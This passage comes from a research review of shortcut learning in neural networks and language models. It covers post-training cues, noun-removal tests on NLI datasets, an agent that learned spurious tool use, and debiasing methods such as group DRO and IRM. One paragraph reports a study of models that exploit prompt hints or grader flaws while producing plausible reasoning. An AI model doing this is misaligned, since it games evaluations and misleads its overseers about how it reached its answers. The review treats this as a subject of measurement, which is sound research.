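They also tested existing models, and GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of reworded sentiment questions fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when the pattern came from outside its presumed training domain. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm what data those models had trained on. For each question, they also counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it answered incorrectly. A model that fails a prompt will usually fail a reworded version too, so some of the drop would appear even without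 a shortcut.

### Cues from post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model on curated examples of behaviours such as following instructions, refusing harmful requests and writing code. This stage, called *post-training*, can also introduce shortcuts. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe how the examples for each behaviour tend to come in separate batches, each with its own style. If the coding examples happen to be formally worded, a model may learn to answer formally worded prompts with code.

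Murray and colleagues built an automated search for prompts that make models fail, which combines features of prompts and keeps the combinations that produce the worst responses. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 is 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question triggered a rebuttal. Of the 75 prompts the search ended with for each model and behaviour, 52% produced unwarranted rebuttals from Haiku 4.5, compared with 23% from GPT-5.1 and 9% from Claude Opus 4.5.

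These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the search looked for failures. But the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled each version 100 times, most types of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of the responses.

Nobody outside the companies can check which cue caused the commercial models' failures. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, whose training data are public, and traced several of its failures to accidental correlations in those data. This comes much closer to showing which rule a model uses. They did not measure whether the cue was simpler than the intended rule, and they point out that post-training examples rarely show where a behaviour should stop. Ambiguous data may therefore explain much of the problem. All the commercial models in the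 study, which also included Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, have since been replaced by newer versions.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods on synthetic tasks in which a misleading feature was present at a rate of either 10% or 90%. Models often did worse at the higher rate, but not always. In mathematical reasoning, the two methods that learn from preferences between answers were relatively robust. The study measured performance, and its results don't identify which rule the models used.

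### Removing the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight recent language models on MNLI, the dataset McCoy and colleagues had used to fine-tune BERT. They removed all the nouns from each pair of sentences, which leaves people unable to judge many of the pairs, and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. The accuracy of RoBERTa, which they included for comparison, fell from 87.8% to about 72.5%. Guessing would score 33.3%, so RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over chance.

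They did the same with ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues.

| Model | Kept on MNLI, % | Kept on ANLI, % |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

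The models might have recognised MNLI sentences from their pretraining text. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. Some pairs imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided its known cues, such as a "not" in a second sentence that contradicts the first. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs in MNLI's style. When they instead removed the function words that carry the cues, the models kept more of their accuracy on the other pairs.

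The reversal links the surviving accuracy to particular words, which a measurement of lost accuracy alone would not do. The models were current in late 2026, with GPT-4o the main exception. The result doesn't show how the models handle complete sentences, because anyone guessing the relation between two sentences without nouns would pay attention to a "not". With the nouns in place, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2% on ANLI, far above chance, so it must use more than MNLI's cues.

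### Larger models and models that reason

Larger size has had mixed effects on robustness. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems with small edits. On its measure of lost robustness, the model with 8 billion weights scored 10% for spelling changes, while the models with 70 billion and 405 billion each scored only 2%. For added or changed negations, the three models scored 22%, 17% and 18%, from smallest to largest. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The models became less sensitive to irrelevant features of the documents as they grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, but most of the robustness scores were lower at 72 billion than at 32 billion.

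Both papers measure how stable the answers were, so neither shows a larger model replacing one rule with another. Newer models have also surpassed the ones they test. The two OLMo 3 models allow a more direct comparison because they were trained on the same data. The larger one scored 10 points higher on intact ANLI sentences, but both kept almost the same share of their accuracy on MNLI when the nouns were removed.

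Reasoning before answering may matter more. Grok 4.7 was the only model in the noun experiment that worked through each problem first, and the only one that kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because the result comes from one model on 400 examples per task, and they did not correct its scores for answer bias as they did for most of the other models.

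Written reasoning can also hide a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) considers models that use a hint in the prompt, or a flaw in the program that grades them, and still produce a plausible series of steps. It counts a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer passes with the hint or flaw present and fails once it is removed. This tests directly whether the model depends on the hint or flaw, as Yang and colleagues did with their planted signals, but it can miss a model that copies an answer from a hint when it could also have solved the problem.

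*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an *agent*, a language model that can call tools, with rewards on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems. Its tools were a search engine and a Python interpreter. Some of the factual questions carried a planted tag that looked like a web index number, and the agent learned a simple rule to search when the tag was present. Adding the tag to mathematics problems, where searching is useless, raised the measure of unnecessary searches by 39.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 19.9 points on a harder set.

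The reverse experiment mostly failed to produce a shortcut. With a cue for code planted in the mathematics problems, the agent made barely more Python calls on factual questions (at most 3.8 points more), even though the cue was just as unevenly distributed. During training, the agent had steadily improved at the factual questions but barely improved at mathematics. Perhaps the agent adopts a cue only on tasks where it is still learning to earn more reward. If so, knowing how predictive and simple a cue is would not be enough to tell whether a pretrained model will adopt it.

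## Does weakening the simplicity bias or changing the data help?

If simplicity bias causes shortcuts, weakening the bias should lead a network trained on the same data to learn more complex rules instead. Making the shortcut less accurate in the training data should also change which rule the network learns, even if its bias stays the same. Most methods for making these changes were designed to improve accuracy, but their results also test both predictions.

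### Training models to differ

Shah and colleagues gained nothing from averaging independently trained networks, because all of them relied on the same simple feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, instead trained many small classifiers together and penalised them for being alike. They compared *input gradients*, which describe how a classifier's highest score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Two classifiers that both read the digit in a collage have similar gradients. For classifiers g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>, the similarity on an example h is

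∇g<sub>1</sub>(h) · ∇g<sub>2</sub>(h).

Training minimises the usual losses of all the classifiers plus a constant times this similarity, summed over all pairs of classifiers and all examples. Each classifier still has to fit the labels, but the similarity penalty pushes them to use different parts of the input.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four images: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. In the training data, any of the four predicts the label. Each test set randomises all but one of the images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model on each test set.

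| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models differing only in seed | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 96 models trained to differ | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that image predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

In five repetitions with 32 models each, all the models trained without the penalty used only the digit, even though the other features could be learned from the same data. This supports the simplicity explanation, although the penalty would push models away from any rule they had in common, simple or not.

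The gains on realistic images were small. One dataset shows six activities, each in a typical place during training (climbing on rock) and elsewhere in the test (climbing on ice). Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1% with the best of 64 models, but simply penalising large gradients gave 67.0%. On a benchmark that tests networks on an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2% with the best model. Teney and colleagues picked the best models by their test accuracy, so someone without the test labels might pick worse ones.

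### Learning the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and three other researchers changed the network's activation function, which they represented as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the curve fixed. An outer loop measured that network's loss on separate validation examples and moved the points to reduce it. They then used the finished curve to train new networks in the ordinary way. They measured a network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

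The usual simplicity bias was already close to the best for classifying images. When started from ReLU, the search over activation functions ended near GELU, a widely used smooth variant, and accuracy hardly changed.

A different bias worked better when the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports that accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1% on house numbers and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10, but by at most three points on digits and clothing. A curve that helped on one dataset could hurt on another. The one learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on digits from 76.7% to 57.6%.

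Learned activations also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, though the best level of complexity varied between datasets. On 22 algorithmic tasks, a single learned activation averaged 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The score is described as accuracy in the text, but the figure caption suggests that it also reflects how fast networks learned the easier tasks. Networks learned one version of modular addition about ten times faster.

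The researchers attribute these gains to a preference for more complex functions, which is correct by their measure of complexity. But the curves learned for modular addition looked like sine waves, and the compact algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for this task uses sines and cosines. The new activation may therefore have given the network a shorter way to express that algorithm, without weakening any preference for short descriptions.

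The experiments included a shortcut task, with collages of a digit and a photograph in ten classes. The ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the photograph. The researchers then learned an activation function using validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. This function made the network rely more on the photograph, but accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on collages where only the photograph was informative. With enough training, the network still came to rely mainly on the digit.

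### When a weaker bias does harm

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, an optimiser that lacks one form of simplicity bias. SGD tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them at about the same rate. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update is about equally large in every direction it contains.

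They trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. As they made it brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps when that feature is the intended one and hurts when it is the shortcut. (They compared each optimiser at its best moment on the digits without the pixel, which one can identify only by knowing that the digit is the intended feature.)

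In another task, seven input sources encoded the same four numbers in different ways, and a network had to pass the numbers on to seven outputs. It was trained on 14 of the 49 input-output pairs. The general rule was also the simple one, and SGD found it, learning a shared solution that worked for the other 35 pairs. A simplified version of Muon, without the simplicity bias, fitted the 14 but failed on the rest.

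*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* reports a related pattern in CLIP models whose activation functions or internal signal scale had been adjusted. Models counted as more strongly biased if they responded more to coarse image structure than to fine detail. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias tended to have better out-of-distribution accuracy but less resistance to direct adversarial attacks. These results are correlational, and the out-of-distribution tests did not necessarily set a simple shortcut against a complex rule, but they still count against weakening the bias as a general remedy.

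### Making the shortcut cost more bits

Changing the data leaves the learner's bias alone and changes how many bits the shortcut needs per label. If the shortcut gives the wrong answer for a share q of the examples, that cost is

−q log<sub>2</sub> q − (1 − q) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q).

For the earlier example of a 50-bit shortcut and a 500-bit general rule, this gives:

| Examples that contradict the shortcut | Shortcut's cost per label, in bits | Crossover size |
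|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | never |
| 1% | 0.081 | 5,570 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 1,570 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 960 |
| 50% | 1 | 450 |

The first few examples that contradict the shortcut matter most, because they let the network eventually switch to the general rule, which it would otherwise never do. This is consistent with the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues, whose networks switched to the hierarchical rule after seeing some sentences that only that rule fits.

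*Rebalancing* gives every group the same weight. If the two classes are equally common, the background then doesn't help predict the label, so encoding each label from it takes a full bit. One way to rebalance is to discard pictures, but the smallest waterbirds group has only 56, so a balanced set would have 224. That is below the 450 in the table, so discarding can work only if the general rule is already short for the network, for example after pretraining. Repeating or upweighting the rare pictures keeps all the data, but memorising the same 240 exceptions takes no more bits however often they appear.

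*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares random training subsets with balanced ones. On waterbirds, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 44.7% to 89.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 92.2%. On MNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy from 32.5% to 62.3% without changing the average. The two-part code predicts this, but any learner that follows predictive features would respond in the same direction, so the result is better evidence for the role of predictivity than for the role of simplicity.

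Sagawa and colleagues proposed *group DRO*, which minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. A rule that predicts from the background with 95% confidence has a loss of 4.32 bits on each waterbird on land, and under group DRO its low loss on the common groups can't offset this.

None of this works if the correlation is perfect, because some groups are then missing from the training data, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out. Somebody has to add examples of those groups, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes methods that synthesise the missing combinations or swap shortcut features between pictures. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, instead blend the internal representations of ordinary examples with those of exceptions from the same class. They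 report better accuracy on exceptions in language tasks without losing accuracy on the majority.

*Adding environments* does not always make the shortcut less favourable. Suppose the shape of a digit predicts its label correctly 75% of the time in two environments, while its colour, the shortcut, does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Over the pooled data, encoding each label takes 0.61 bits using colour and 0.81 using shape, so colour still has the advantage. If the network can recognise the environment, more data may even favour the shortcut, as in Marty and colleagues' experiment with watermarks.

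*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) therefore adds a penalty for features that would need a different classifier in each environment. In this example, using one colour classifier for both environments raises the loss by only 0.014 bits per label compared with using the best one for each. With shape, the loss doesn't rise at all. The penalty would need about 14 times the weight of the ordinary loss before shape alone gave a lower total loss than colour alone.

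### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studied edits that randomly replace a suspected shortcut but keep the label, such as moving a bird to a random background. In a simplified model, each feature's vote is weighted by the log odds that it is right. The weight is 2.0 for a bird feature that is right 88% of the time, 2.9 for a background that is right 95% of the time, and 2.2 for a watermark that is right 90% of the time.

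If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.7, and the answer is right. Randomising the background in training removes its contribution, so the total falls to 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If the background and watermark are both misleading, the same change raises the total from −3.1 to −0.2. Removing one shortcut can therefore make results worse for one group even though the worst-case total improves.

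Alavi found this pattern on bird photographs with added watermarks. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

In another experiment, Alavi trained networks from random weights to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts that each agreed with the label 95% of the time. All four should mislead at once in only about six pictures per million, so the 8,000 training pictures probably included none of these cases. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, while randomising all four shortcuts gave about 71%. Retraining only the last layer on edited pictures reached 19.0%, compared with 95.7% for the pretrained network in the bird experiment, apparently because the network trained from scratch had never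 represented the animals well enough for this to work.

### Hiding the shortcut

One can also mask the shortcut or leave it out of the input, as Yang and colleagues did by giving their restricted learner only the current subproblem. If an image's background is hidden, a rule based on it saves no bits and is no longer a candidate, unless the network can infer the background from the rest of the image.

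A softer method gives the network the whole image but penalises it for depending on marked regions. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses this approach and notes that a network may rely more on any unmarked shortcut. Finding every shortcut by inspection is difficult. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that networks can use features people don't notice, and that the heat maps meant to show what a network relies on can be unreliable.

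### Where does knowledge of the intended rule come in?

All these methods need some indication of which rule is intended. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled examples and labels cannot provide it. In the example with colour and shape, shape was right 75% of the time everywhere and colour varied between 80% and 90%. If colour were instead right 85% of the time everywhere and shape varied between 70% and 80%, the pooled data could be exactly the same, but the stable feature would be colour.

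They built both versions with handwritten digits and tested four methods on data where the unstable feature had become misleading. *Learning from failure* gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network misclassifies. EIIL uses a biased network to infer the environments. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Environments given? | Shape intended | Colour intended |
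|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM did well on both. EIIL succeeded when its built-in assumption held and failed when the roles were reversed. IRM doesn't need anyone to name the shortcut, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that its environments must differ in how the shortcut relates to the label.

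The other methods get this knowledge in different places:

| Method | Source of knowledge about the intended rule |
|---|---|
| Models trained to differ | The choice of one model from the collection |
| Learned activation functions | The validation examples |
| Rebalancing and group DRO | Group labels |
| Added or synthesised examples | The choice of which combinations to add |
| Edits and masks | The choice of what may change or should not matter |
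| Learning from failure | The assumption that the shortcut is easier to learn |

Several recent methods don't use group labels in training. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to find where it relies too much on the wrong features, and *Elastic Representation* (2025) also claims to need no group information. But researchers often still use group labels to choose between trained models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that all the methods it compares use group information to make this choice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the validation scores used for this choice were often a poor guide to test performance, particularly when an algorithm had inferred the labels.

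*ShortcutProbe* (2025) comes closer to working without such labels because it detects likely shortcuts automatically. In Alavi's tests, which did not use group labels to select it, it raised worst-group accuracy on waterbirds from 74.1% to 85.6%. It did not improve results on two versions of Spawrious, another image benchmark. Lin and colleagues proved that any such method must rely on an assumption about what shortcuts look like, and that assumption can fail. Publication can also introduce knowledge of the intended rule. Teney and colleagues argue that methods that don't improve test-set results rarely get published, so a field can select for assumptions that suit its benchmarks even if no single paper uses the test labels.

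Alavi also tried to get the knowledge from other AI models. Models describe how the classifier's mistakes differ from its confident successes, and a language model discards differences that concern the object itself. An image editor then changes what remains, and another model checks that the label still holds. No person labels the groups, but the method depends on the language model having learned that a bird's surroundings don't determine its species. Worst-group accuracy on waterbirds reached 80.0% with generated edits and 93.5% when the system selected from the benchmark's own exact edits. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of ordinary training.
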